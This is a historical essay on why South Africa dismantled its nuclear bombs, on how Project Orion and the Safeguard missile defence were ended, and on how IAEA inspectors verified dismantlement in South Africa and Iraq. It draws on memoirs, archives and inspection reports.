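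Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, is more sceptical than Stumpf about security as a motive. He drew on dozens of interviews with South African policymakers and found that the timing of the main decisions fits a response to outside threats. But the threat was remote even when the government built the bombs, nuclear deterrence was of limited use against it, and officials were confused about what the weapons were for. If the military case for the bombs was weak from the start, losing it cannot be the whole reason South Africa gave them up.

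South African diplomats had made a similar argument before the accords. In an unsigned Department of Foreign Affairs paper dated September 1988, the writer asked "against whom and how effectively" the country could use such a weapon in sparsely populated Africa. The writer argued that the deterrent had not stopped ANC attacks, boycotts or sanctions, and that confirming the bomb's existence might provoke the superpowers into acting first. Van Wyk and Möser think the foreign minister, Pik Botha, or his most senior official probably wrote it. At the time, Armscor still wanted to develop the arsenal further. The paper is valuable because it predates de Klerk's presidency and was not written to explain a decision already made.

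Kelley found similar doubts in the armed forces, which seemed reluctant to adopt the bombs and set few requirements for them. He attributes the end of the programme partly to late delivery and rivalry between its institutions. Because of a serious safety defect, the programme produced no usable weapon between 1982 and 1988, when the war made one seem most necessary. This delay helps explain why the bombs had few defenders, but it accounts less well for the timing of the cancellation. The engineers completed most of the usable weapons in 1988 and 1989, and De Klerk cancelled the programme just after it had overcome its worst technical problem.

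### Ending isolation, and American pressure

The 1988 diplomatic paper also argued that South Africa would gain more national pride from becoming a respected member of the international community than from revealing a bomb. According to the FW de Klerk Foundation, Pik Botha later urged de Klerk, the new president, to improve relations with the world by releasing Nelson Mandela, the imprisoned ANC leader, and dismantling the bombs so that the country could join the NPT.

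This explains the timing of the order better than isolation alone does. South Africa had been isolated since the 1970s, but Stumpf says that officials saw little point in joining the treaty while apartheid continued, because other countries would not have rewarded them for it. Political reform made joining more worthwhile. De Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and released Mandela in February 1990, the same month he signed the dismantling order.

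The government's wish to join the NPT also explains why it did not just store the bombs. The treaty allows only five members, the recognised nuclear powers, to have nuclear weapons. In a later article, *Disarmament dividend*, Möser (2025) argues that a secret arsenal would have barred South Africa from joining legally and damaged the new state's legitimacy. South Africa gained from giving up its weapons. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions, and in 1995 South African diplomats helped persuade other members to extend the NPT indefinitely.

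American pressure is harder to connect to the order. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor, and it later blocked enriched uranium meant for the Koeberg power station. Stumpf thinks these measures pushed the government towards the bomb and took away what little leverage the Americans had. As a senior AEC official, he had reason to resent the sanctions, but the dates support his view, because South Africa built all its bombs after the fuel cut-off.

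By 1990 Washington was pressing South Africa to sign the NPT. Nic von Wielligh, a physicist who had worked on the programme since 1975, recalls in *The Bomb* (von Wielligh and von Wielligh-Steyn) that the Americans wanted this done "before the ANC comes to power". The government still did not join until more than sixteen months after the order to dismantle the weapons. Möser found that it wanted neighbouring states to join as well, so that it could present the treaty as a political victory. He also found that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to press those states to join. The government also feared a backlash from white conservatives, who might see the signature as another surrender.

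Outside pressure therefore helps explain when South Africa joined the treaty more than why it dismantled its weapons. Niel Barnard, who headed the National Intelligence Service, told Möser in 2017 that he and others had wanted Western concessions in return for joining. According to van Wyk and Möser, nobody passed their list of concessions to Washington or London. Liberman gives economic incentives more weight and finds the decision consistent with a government that had become more sensitive to them. The two positions are compatible if officials expected benefits without negotiating for them.

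### A president who did not want the bombs

De Klerk moved to give up the weapons within weeks of taking office, so his arrival best explains the timing. He later said he had doubted their value since he first learned of them as a minister, because they were useless in a "bush war" and he could not contemplate destroying a city in a neighbouring country.

Accounts differ on how open the question was when de Klerk put it to his experts. Foreign Affairs describes a committee that weighed the benefits and liabilities of keeping the deterrent. Stumpf says de Klerk ordered an investigation into dismantling it completely so that South Africa could join the NPT. Stumpf's version fits better with what de Klerk had told his advisers in September, and it suggests the committee was working out the consequences of a choice he had already made.

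The evidence for de Klerk's early doubts is mostly his own word. Van Wyk and Möser write that he "played the moral card", and they list him as a member of the cabinet committee that P. W. Botha set up in 1978 to plan the manufacture of the bombs. He may have had private misgivings while serving on it, but nobody has produced a document from those years that records them. His actions in 1989 are much better evidence of what he wanted than the reasons he gave later.

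The institutions that might have resisted de Klerk had also lost some of their interest in nuclear weapons. By late 1989 Armscor thought satellites and conventional delivery systems had a better future. The AEC had also moved towards joining the NPT, partly because its enrichment services looked too expensive for the world market, even if membership ended the restrictions on South African uranium sales. De Klerk remembered no forceful opposition. Liberman finds some evidence that organisational interests shaped the programme, but he considers politicians decisive both in building the bombs and in giving them up. Purkitt and Burgess (2002), in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions*, criticised Liberman for leaving out political psychology. Their criticism is reasonable because the decision depended so heavily on one leader.

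Some of the people who had built the weapons disagreed with the leaders' decision to end the programme. Von Wielligh and von Wielligh-Steyn describe a meeting in early 1990 at which de Klerk told senior scientists and officials that it was over. Von Wielligh thought the speech was brief and awkward. He and his colleagues felt betrayed, but they obeyed.

### The prospect of an ANC government

The most disputed motive is white leaders' wish to keep a black majority government from inheriting the bombs. De Klerk never gave this as a reason. According to MacKinnon, Möser accepted that some officials may have worried about it but found no support in the archives or his interviews for it as a motive.

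Möser's earlier article with van Wyk contains contrary evidence. On 14 November 1989, Richard Carter of the Department of Foreign Affairs attended a lunch with AEC officials. His record of it, *Main Points Arising from Luncheon on 14 November 1989* (Carter, 1989), covers the consequences of the ANC gaining power. Van Wyk and Möser say that the AEC wanted to join the NPT as soon as possible because of that prospect. Barnard went further in a statement printed in von Wielligh's book, calling the danger of handing the capability to the ANC an important reason for dismantling it and mentioning Mandela's closeness to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi.

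Carter's memo and Barnard's explanation show that senior officials had the succession in mind when the government made its decision, even though the ANC was still banned. Neither proves what de Klerk was thinking, because the memo concerns the AEC's reasons for wanting the treaty and Barnard was explaining the decision many years later.

Stumpf said he never had the impression that de Klerk feared the ANC would use the bombs irresponsibly. But he added that the transfer of power from a white minority to a black majority was already complicated, and asked how anyone would hand the bombs over and whether the world would accept Mandela with nuclear weapons. Those problems were still a reason to get rid of the bombs before the transfer. Stumpf and Barnard disagree about whether leaders distrusted the ANC, but both describe officials who thought leaving the arsenal to the next government would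 cause serious trouble.

The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the government kept most of its HEU. If it had mainly wanted to deny the ANC a bomb, it would have disposed of the HEU, the hardest part to replace. Carter's memo mentions degrading enriched material, so officials had discussed doing so. The HEU they kept was under IAEA inspection, and the ANC government inherited it. Money was one reason for keeping it. According to Foreign Affairs, the AEC estimated in 1993 that selling the HEU would bring in 15 million rand, while using it to produce medical isotopes would earn 400 to 500 million rand over ten years. The AEC also reportedly tried to sell the material abroad before the 1994 election. The ANC objected, and Stumpf assured its representatives in July 1993 that the AEC would not sell during the transition.

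The destruction of records fits the succession motive better. Without designs, a new government would need longer to build a bomb from the HEU. According to von Wielligh, de Klerk's own reason was that a future NPT member had a duty not to pass detailed plans to anyone. That could justify shredding weapon drawings, but it does not explain why officials also destroyed policy papers. In 1992, when officials began shredding many of the nuclear records, de Klerk also authorised the intelligence service to burn 44 tonnes of other material, according to The Round Table's *Apartheid Guns and Money*. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded that the wider purge was meant to keep records from the next government, and officials may have destroyed the nuclear policy papers for the same reason.

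### Three years of concealment

The government could have disclosed the programme much earlier. On 17 November 1989, Carter proposed that South Africa "come clean", according to the archive's summary of *Letter, Richard Carter to Herbert Beukes* (Carter, 1989). De Klerk's committee advised against this, and the dismantling remained top secret.

Participants later gave two main reasons. Stumpf told ISIS that political strife at home made an admission difficult, and that the government feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. The Iraq inspections began only in 1991. They may explain why South Africa stayed silent when it joined the NPT that July, but they cannot explain the committee's advice in November 1989. Foreign Affairs still attributes that advice partly to Iraq. Someone appears to have mistaken a later justification for a reason behind the original decision, which is easy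 to do from memory and hard to correct when the papers are gone.

Fear of a reaction at home is more plausible for 1989. White conservatives were watching de Klerk closely as he prepared to begin talks with the ANC. News that he was also giving up a secret nuclear arsenal could have strengthened his opponents. Secrecy also kept the ANC from demanding a say in what happened to the bombs. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces, later claimed that de Klerk had briefed Mandela fully and that Mandela had pressed for dismantling, but van Wyk and Möser consider this highly doubtful.

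When South Africa joined the NPT, Pik Botha said only that it had the potential to build a bomb and that it had a plant that had produced weapons-grade uranium. IAEA inspectors soon suspected more, because the country had declared a large stock of weapons-grade uranium metal. News reports followed, and in late 1992 the ANC began demanding a full account. In his March 1993 speech disclosing the bombs, de Klerk acknowledged that the accusations were beginning to resemble a campaign. The disclosure was voluntary in that no treaty required it, but by then staying silent was losing the government some of the trust it had dismantled the bombs to gain. At the time of the speech, the government was still hiding a chemical and biological weapons programme.

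De Klerk described earlier official statements as neither lies nor the full truth. The memoirs also call for caution. Participants disagree about when the programme became military: de Klerk said 1974, Stumpf said 1977 and Armscor said 1978. The later dates allow the scientists who did the early work to describe it as peaceful. In a review of von Wielligh's book, the scholar Or Rabinowitz found that his professional pride sometimes obscured the fact that the bombs could destroy cities.

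Participants also agree that South Africa never meant to use the bombs in war. According to ISIS, Roger Jardine, who coordinated the ANC's science policy, did not believe them and thought the government would have dropped the bombs on black Africans to defend white rule. MacKinnon criticises Möser's book for giving little attention to the ANC's position on nuclear weapons and to black politics generally. ANC records could show what the movement knew before 1993 and whether its leaders wanted to keep the bombs. They are unlikely to reveal de Klerk's motives, and his government destroyed many of the papers that might have.

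## Project Orion and the Safeguard missile defence: systems stopped by budgets and treaties

In August 1969, less than four months before he renounced biological weapons, President Nixon won a Senate vote to build a missile defence called Safeguard. Congress closed it in February 1976, months after the Army had finished it. Project Orion, the plan for a bomb-driven spacecraft, had ended in 1965. Nobody renounced either system, but the officials who controlled the money decided that neither was worth funding, and in both cases a treaty had reduced what the money could buy.

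### What the Orion team had shown

The Orion spacecraft would have carried about a thousand small nuclear bombs and set one off behind it every second or so. Each explosion would have thrown a cloud of hot material against a metal plate at the back of the ship, and shock absorbers would have reduced the jolt to the crew. The cloud would have reached about 120,000 degrees, but only for a few hundred microseconds, too briefly for the heat to get through the plate.

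Orion's advantage was a much faster exhaust. Dyson explained that a chemical rocket expels gas at no more than about 4 km per second, and that its starting weight roughly triples each time a mission needs another 4 km per second of speed. For a journey needing 16 km per second, the rocket would have to weigh more than 50 times what it delivered. Orion's designers expected an effective exhaust speed of at least 18 km per second, so for the same journey Orion would have to weigh less than three times what it delivered.

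The contractor, General Atomic, tested parts of the idea separately. *Orion Space Propulsion* (Nance, Burke and Woodcock, 1965) described the results a few months after the government decided to end the project. Nance had directed Orion, Burke was an Air Force officer and Woodcock worked for NASA.

| Question | Evidence by 1965 | What remained to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Would the craft fly steadily? | A small model flew on five charges of TNT, to about 200 feet by the contractor's account | Flight at full size, or on nuclear explosions |
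| Would the plate and shock absorbers survive repeated blows? | Scaled-down parts withstood repeated chemical explosions at full-scale pressures | A full-size assembly |
| Would the heat destroy the plate? | Calculations, partly confirmed with hot gas driven by chemical explosives | The effect of faster gas, which required underground nuclear tests |
| Would the bombs throw their material as predicted? | A computer model closely matched a high-altitude nuclear test in 1962 | The bombs themselves |

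Dyson wrote that nobody had seriously challenged the technical findings. Few outsiders could have, because the basic facts were secret until October 1964. Even sympathetic observers thought the work was at an early stage. Woodcock placed Orion "in the concept stage". Kantrowitz (2002), a physicist who had favoured nuclear propulsion, wrote in the review *Project Orion* that Orion never reached any meaningful test.

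### Who ended Orion

Dyson held four groups responsible for Orion's end: the Defense Department, the heads of NASA, the promoters of the 1963 test-ban treaty, and scientists who took no interest in propulsion. He accepted that all had respectable motives. The project cost little. Dyson put the total at $10 million over seven years and Bille (2022) at about $11 million. Bernstein writes in *Reflections on Project Orion* that he was one of about fifty people the project employed at its height.

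Orion never had a secure sponsor. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the first two years and dropped the project in 1960. The Air Force then took it on, but by law could fund only projects that met a military requirement. Dyson thought this was disastrous. Officers who wanted to explore the planets had to argue for weapons, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and his research director, Harold Brown, saw that the military uses were spurious or undesirable.

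Declassified letters and budget papers show more military interest than Dyson's account suggests. According to The Space Review's *Starfleet was closer than you think*, the head of Strategic Air Command signed a formal requirement in January 1961 for an armed orbital base with Orion propulsion. In 1962 General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, requested $1.36 billion over five years for the base and its engines, more than a hundred times what the government spent on Orion. The civilian Air Force secretary approved LeMay's programme but did not ask for the money, because he expected McNamara to refuse. That November, Brown wrote that it was "far from clear" that a substantial investment was justified. The article strongly favours Orion, but the documents show that the generals had a military mission for it and that their civilian superiors didn't want to pay for it.

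NASA rejected Orion in February 1960 and again in September 1961, according to Orion Drive's *History of Project Orion*. Kantrowitz quotes NASA's explanation that diverting funds from nearer-term projects would be extremely difficult. NASA paid for a small study in 1963. The Air Force then said it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution, and NASA declined in December 1964.

Dyson thought NASA's leaders feared public opinion, since any official who thought of Orion would imagine a shipload of bombs "wiping out half of Florida". Woodcock's analysis suggests a more ordinary reason. A first Mars landing in a favourable year would have needed 367 tons in Earth orbit with Orion and 833 tons with the nuclear rocket NASA was already developing, but Woodcock did not consider the saving decisive because the other rocket was much further along. Orion had a much larger advantage on more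 ambitious missions, such as landing twenty people on Mars for four months, but he could not say whether anyone would ever want such a mission. He also warned that a launch accident could burn plutonium and scatter it widely.

### Whether the test ban was decisive

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, prohibited nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Orion could not fly without breaking it, but underground tests remained legal, and research continued for more than a year. In *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion (Orion) Technical Status Summary and Ground-Oriented Development Plan*, Day and Nance (1965) proposed using only chemical explosives and underground nuclear tests to prepare an engine for preliminary flight tests, and leaving explosions in space until the final phase. The treaty therefore allowed most of Orion's development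 but not its flight, and any sponsor would have had to spend heavily without knowing whether flight would ever be legal.

Even without the treaty, Orion would probably not have survived as a serious project. NASA had refused it twice and Brown had rejected a large investment before the negotiators finished the treaty. The best counterargument is that NASA's engineers became interested in 1963, just as the treaty made nuclear explosions harder to defend, and that without it their case might have been stronger the following year. But NASA would still have had to find the money and persuade the public to accept radioactive fallout.

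Dyson had a stake in these events, and his article leaves out his own part in them. In a 1998 Web of Stories interview, *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he recalled spending the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which his article names among the treaty's promoters. He had plotted the number of nuclear tests each year, found that it doubled about every three years, and concluded that only a ban would stop the increase. He supported the ban knowing that it meant "saying goodbye to Orion".

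Dyson also had doubts about fallout that he left out of his 1965 article. He had estimated that each flight would cause about one death from cancer, and Kantrowitz dates his loss of enthusiasm to 1959. Yet in the article he described Orion as the first major expansion of technology in modern history to be suppressed for political reasons. By 2012, in a foreword that Bernstein later published, he considered the political and environmental objections still valid and probably permanent, and wrote that small robotic probes had left a ship of Orion's size with nothing useful to do. The 1965 article is reliable on the order of events, which other records support, but it understates the case against Orion.

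### How Safeguard won approval

Safeguard used radars to guide nuclear-armed interceptors towards incoming missiles. Long-range Spartans would attack warheads above the atmosphere, and faster Sprints would attack those that got through. The Army had designed most of the equipment for Sentinel, President Johnson's plan to protect the country from a small Chinese attack. Residents near the proposed sites protested, partly because they feared that the bases would become targets. President Nixon planned up to twelve sites, moved them away from cities, and gave priority to defending America's nuclear-armed Minuteman missiles against the Soviet Union.

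Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, used Nixon's archives to show that the system's supporters disagreed about its purpose and that many insiders doubted it would work. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told him in March 1969 that it "can't really do the job". Nixon lobbied senators hard. On 6 August the Senate voted 51 to 49 to reject an amendment that would have barred deployment (Voteview, *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*). In another vote that day, Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie in Safeguard's favour.

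Safeguard met its objectives in 47 of 54 system tests, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1975* (1978). But those tests did not reproduce a large nuclear attack. Each site relied on one big radar to guide its interceptors, although the Army had asked for two, so an enemy could disable the whole site by destroying that radar. An attacker could also send more warheads than the interceptors could handle.

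In 1970 Henry Kissinger told the President that, according to an Army analysis, the first phase of Safeguard would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. That April, Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its military missions. Spinardi finds it harder to explain why the government approved Safeguard than why it later shut the system down.

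### The treaty and the closure

American and Soviet negotiators were already discussing limits on missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, one near its capital and one near a field of long-range missiles. The Senate had refused to support a site in Washington, so the United States kept only the one near Grand Forks, North Dakota. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow.

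Nixon later wrote that he had wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Spinardi found no conclusive evidence for or against this but doubts that bargaining was Nixon's only purpose. Nixon pressed for population defence, the part that supporters of arms control most disliked, and in May 1969 Kissinger told him that a complete ban was probably not in the American interest.

In the summer of 1973, before Safeguard was finished, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Army to prepare for reduced operations, according to Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*. The site began limited operations in April 1975 and reached full strength on 28 September, with 30 Spartans and 70 Sprints. That same day the House Appropriations Committee recommended closing it. Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, quotes the committee's reasoning that Safeguard's usefulness would be "essentially nullified". Soviet missiles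 now carried several warheads that could strike separate targets, and a single site could not stop them all.

On 2 October, the House voted to close the site, and the Senate agreed in November. President Gerald Ford signed the law on 9 February 1976, and the mission ended the next day. Safeguard had run for about ten months, less than five of them at full strength.

By then the government had spent nearly $6 billion of a planned $10.3 billion, according to Schwartz. Spinardi puts the cost at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. Most of that money could not be recovered in 1975, so closing the site could save only future costs. The Historic American Engineering Record's *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC* quotes a critic who accused Congress of scrapping a key defence, "already paid for", to save some operating funds. Closure also hurt the surrounding area, where about 1,500 people in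 the town of Langdon had held jobs connected with the system.

In 1969, opponents feared that once construction began, the companies and officials involved would make Safeguard impossible to stop. Spinardi argues that they were wrong because almost nobody was firmly committed to it. The Army's missile defence agency preferred a different design, Bell Laboratories wanted no more such contracts, and no legal obligation prevented its closure.

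### Restraint when the owner expects little

Fear of fallout and of an arms race made both systems harder to defend politically, but officials could reject these moral objections and still refuse to pay. Brown wrote about risk and return, and the House committee wrote about Soviet warheads. The federal government was the only customer, so once it withdrew, no private buyer could keep either system going.

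Safeguard is better evidence than Orion that restraint is possible. Congress closed a working system after the country had spent billions on it, although the treaty allowed the United States to keep it and the Soviet Union still had its own. Orion's sponsors gave up only a system they hoped to build. Neither case shows that a government will give up a system it considers valuable, since even many of Safeguard's backers had expected little from it.

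### What survived

The Army removed all of Safeguard's missiles by mid-1976. One Pentagon official complained that the House had wanted wheat growing on the site, but Congress let the Army keep the long-range radar, which the Army converted to give early warning of attack.

Research on missile defence continued, and in 1983 President Ronald Reagan began a much larger programme based on lasers, space-based systems and interceptors that would destroy their targets by hitting them. Between then and early 1997, the United States spent $51 billion (in 1996 dollars) on missile defence, more than twice Schwartz's figure for Safeguard. President George W. Bush approved a new national system in 2002, the year the United States left the ABM Treaty. Spinardi attributes the revival less to better technology than to a change in the expected attack, from a huge Soviet one to a few missiles from a country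 such as North Korea or Iran. The case against Safeguard had depended on the size of the Soviet arsenal, so it weakened when planners began preparing for a smaller attack.

No comparable change revived Orion, although many of its records survived. According to *'We'll make Saturn by '70'* (Hague, 2002), Dyson's son George collected them for a history of the project and sent NASA 1,759 pages. A few months later he received a draft NASA report on the same kind of propulsion. The participants' memories did not last as well. Bernstein, who thought in 2020 that he might be the last participant alive, could not remember writing a 1958 report that George Dyson had listed under his name.

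## Inspection reports: how dismantlement was checked in South Africa, Iraq and Libya

International inspectors went to South Africa, Iraq and Libya to check whether each had ended its nuclear weapons programme. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, calls these the three major cases of such verification. He is the weapons engineer who examined the South African designs, and he was an inspector in all three countries. He describes the work in unusual detail, though he is also defending what he and his colleagues did. There was no systematic international verification when Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union, and international inspectors never checked the destruction of the American biological weapons.

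### Correctness and completeness

A state that accepts full IAEA inspection begins by declaring its nuclear material and facilities. The declaration is correct if everything in it exists as described, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the listed places, weighing the material and analysing samples. To check completeness, they have to look for things the state has not mentioned in places it has not listed. Finding nothing is good evidence that the declaration is complete only if the search would probably have found anything hidden.

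*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* is a set of conversations that PNNL, an American government laboratory, recorded with former inspectors. One of them recalls working out the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the office of Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA. Those present debated whether a correct declaration was by definition complete, and decided it was not. Until then the agency had concentrated on what states declared. It began to look beyond those declarations because it had failed to detect a secret weapons programme that Iraq built while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites.

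### The 1991 inventory

South Africa sent the IAEA its list of nuclear material and facilities on 30 October 1991. The list included a large stock of HEU but did not mention weapons. The agency's member states had already asked Blix to verify that the list was complete, and in November he appointed a team of senior inspectors. VERTIC (2021) describes the case as the only practical attempt to verify how much weapons material an enrichment programme had produced outside international inspection.

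The best evidence was the pilot enrichment plant's paperwork, since that plant had made all the HEU. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the AEC first offered only operating records, which the team considered insufficient. The AEC then added its accounts, the history of material transfers between plants, and figures for the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. The electricity figures mattered because a plant that ran longer than its owner admitted would have used more power. The rules required South Africa to keep such records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s.

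The inspectors reconstructed 15 years of operation with hand calculators. They also had to consider whether the AEC had forged the records. South Africa let them take away a few sample pages, and forensic agencies in several countries, including the FBI, dated the ink and confirmed the age of the pages. One inspector told PNNL that he had never doubted the records, because the people who kept them had personal quirks that he thought nobody could fake.

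The team also asked to see places that South Africa had not listed. At Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert, it found a corrugated-metal building that its hosts described as an air force store and workshop. It took samples and reported no evidence of a nuclear test there. No test had taken place, but Vastrap was the abandoned test site. Kelley explains that the building covered one of the two test shafts, and a stand for draining engine oil hid the top of the shaft. He dates the inspectors' first visit to 1993, but the agency's report shows they were there by 1992.

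Much the same happened at Building 5000, near the AEC's main site. Around 1979, scientists had used the building to bring HEU close to a chain reaction and check the calculations behind the bomb, but the AEC described it as a disused laboratory for general reactor research. The inspectors had picked the right places, but they could not establish what either had been for because the equipment was gone and their hosts concealed the purpose.

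In its September 1992 report, the team found no evidence that the list was incomplete but also noted "apparent discrepancies" in the amounts of U-235 at both enrichment plants.

### What a material balance can show

An enrichment plant splits uranium into a product with a larger share of U-235 and waste with a smaller share. Apart from losses inside the plant, what comes out must equal what went in, both for uranium as a whole and for U-235:

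feed = product + waste

feed × feed share = product × product share + waste × waste share

Combining the two equations gives the amount of product:

product = feed × (feed share − waste share) ÷ (product share − waste share)

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent U-235, and makes a product that is 90 percent U-235. These are invented numbers. An inspector who knows the feed and the product share still needs the waste share to work out how much the plant made:

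- If the waste is 0.30 percent U-235, the product is 100,000 kg × 0.411 ÷ 89.70, or about 458 kg.
- If the waste is 0.35 percent U-235, the product is 100,000 kg × 0.361 ÷ 89.65, or about 403 kg.

The difference is about 55 kg, roughly the amount South Africa used in one bomb. An error of 0.05 percentage points in measuring the waste could therefore let a state hide enough material for a bomb, or make an honest state look as if it were hiding that much.

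South Africa had measured its enriched uranium carefully but its waste poorly, because the waste was worth little. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, describes some 600 cylinders that the AEC had filled with waste in layers. The U-235 share of the waste had varied over the years between 0.2 and 0.6 percent. The AEC put the average at 0.456 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. The plant had produced about 370,000 kg of waste, so one standard deviation was about 263 kg of U-235. The AEC's published uncertainty, at two standard deviations, was 526 kg, enough for about ten of its bombs.

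South Africa had apparently declared less HEU than the material balance implied. Cochran estimated the discrepancy at 88 to 105 kg, or about two bombs' worth. The AEC said the uncertainty in the balance was more than five times as large, so South Africa might have hidden the difference, or the difference might never have existed.

The inspectors made four more visits and examined many thousands of documents, including technical reports on uranium lost through chemical reactions inside the plant. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), this work substantially reduced the discrepancy. The team used a separate calculation, based on the plant's operating records, to conclude that the declared HEU matched what the plant could have made. The report gives no figure for the remaining discrepancy. It describes the balance as consistent within normal uncertainties, which is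 a weaker claim than that no HEU was missing.

Outside estimates support the finding. Cochran calculated that South Africa had declared HEU containing 647 to 664 kg of U-235. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) put production at about 990 kg of HEU with an average enrichment of 68 percent, or about 673 kg of U-235. The estimates may share some of the same official data, so their agreement is encouraging but not fully independent confirmation. Cochran thought the total was enough for 12 bombs, twice the number South Africa had finished. The plant kept producing HEU while Armscor's engineers spent years correcting the bomb's safety defect, which would explain the surplus.

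### After the disclosure

Two inspectors were already in South Africa, working on the discrepancies, when de Klerk disclosed the bombs on 24 March 1993. They visited some of the main weapons facilities the next day. A CIA brief from the period described the IAEA's role as new and reported South Africa's claim that it had already destroyed every weapon component, drawing and piece of software. Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA team, may be right that the agency would have had to raise the subject itself if de Klerk had not, but he told PNNL this in hindsight. His reason was that South Africa had far more HEU than its research reactor needed.

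Blix's team added weapons experts and returned in April, June and August. South Africa let them into every place they asked to see, including a disused coal mine where it had once stored the first device. Kelley says it was agreed in advance that the inspectors would not investigate foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution under sanctions laws, or the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. He considers these limits reasonable and says they did not hinder the inspections. Because of them, however, the inspectors could say little about who had helped South Africa. American personnel dealt with the missile programme separately, under a bilateral agreement.

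South Africa had kept "build-history" log books for the finished weapons, with identification numbers for their parts. The inspectors compared these books with the handwritten lists that workers had made as they took the weapons apart, and found that the numbers on the surviving parts matched both. An audit of HEU transfers also showed that Armscor had returned everything the AEC had supplied. But nobody had listed the parts of the first device or of the experimental models. There were also no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the programme, because the staff had considered it ordinary metal.

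Kelley was the only IAEA employee with clearance to see nuclear weapon designs, and he recalls conducting every interview that revealed design details. Perricos remembers spending about four days in a vault full of papers with a Norwegian colleague who could read enough Afrikaans to check them. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully because papers on how each bomb was built could also have revealed its design.

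The inspectors also found that South Africa had not destroyed everything. Engineers had cut up the gun barrels but stored other parts, such as the heavy metal pieces that surrounded the uranium. Kelley calls the destruction haphazard and says that the engineers paid little attention to computer codes or to records at the AEC. He also writes that they removed the HEU but left the rest of each bomb intact until 1993, in case the government wanted to restart the programme. That conflicts with South Africa's account that workers had taken every bomb apart by mid-1991. The inspectors arrived too late to see which account was right. According to every account, the weapons were unusable by April 1993.

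The team recommended destroying the remaining sensitive parts, photographs and drawings. As a practical test of irreversibility, it counted an object as destroyed only if nobody could measure its critical dimensions or recognise its function, and if repairing it would be no quicker or cheaper than designing it again. The team applied the same test to the shafts at Vastrap, the deeper of which went down 391 metres. In July 1993, workers filled them with sand and cast reinforced concrete plugs inside while inspectors watched.

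The archive records were a harder problem because they were both the best proof of what South Africa had built and a guide to building it again. The team asked South Africa to keep them for three months in case questions arose, and then to destroy them. Perricos recalls filling large trucks with paper and burning it in the desert. He accepted that nobody could guarantee there were no other copies.

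### The long work on waste

Within six months the inspectors had a clear picture of the weapons, but accounting for the uranium took far longer. The AEC had piled thousands of drums of waste on a hill, and someone had to estimate how much uranium they contained to complete the accounting. Sampling the drums at random meant reaching some at the back of the stack, and the area was full of cobras. According to Kelley, work on some of the HEU waste lasted until 2012.

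Special monitoring of the former weapons sites and equipment ended in 2004. The IAEA first stated in its report for 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. Kelley takes this as a sign that checking a larger arsenal could take decades, but part of the delay was procedural. Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, explains in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) that the agency gave this finding for states that had accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' access, and South Africa adopted one only in 2002.

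Inspectors spent about 30 person-days in the field checking South Africa's weapons, compared with hundreds checking its uranium. The United States had directed much of the work in Iraq, and after that experience the agency wanted to keep control of the South African findings, so it shared the details with no member state. The files, which held most of the evidence, disappeared in the late 1990s. Someone found part of the material in 2008, but a clerk then destroyed it. The published conclusions survive, but nobody can now check them against the daily notes and photographs.

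Among South Africa's unconventional weapons programmes, only the nuclear programme underwent international verification, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*.

### Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and imposed inspections. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran the inspections, and the IAEA formed an Action Team for the nuclear part. The inspectors had the authority to go anywhere and question anyone.

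Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and covered only what the IAEA already knew. Within weeks, inspectors had found tonnes of undeclared nuclear material and many secret facilities. In September 1991 they raided two office buildings for documents. Iraq took back the documents they found in the first building. At the second, it held the inspectors in a car park for several days because they refused to hand over the papers. They left with two progress reports on the nuclear weapons programme, which guided the inspections for years. Kelley doubts that the IAEA would have discovered the enrichment plants without satellite images and experts from the United States.

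Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its banned missiles and chemical weapons itself in the summer of 1991, along with its biological weapons and many of the records. When it later admitted this, it could not document how much it had destroyed. Inspectors could dig up fragments, but they could not show that the fragments accounted for everything. Iraq had already lied so often that its statements carried little weight, even when they were true.

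South Africa had also destroyed weapons in secret before any inspector arrived. But it had kept the HEU, the plant records and numbered parts, and it let inspectors question the people who had done the work. Outsiders also wanted different outcomes for South Africa and Iraq. Several governments were eager to welcome a reforming South Africa, while Kelley describes American officials pressing his team as late as 2003 to say that issues in Iraq remained unresolved.

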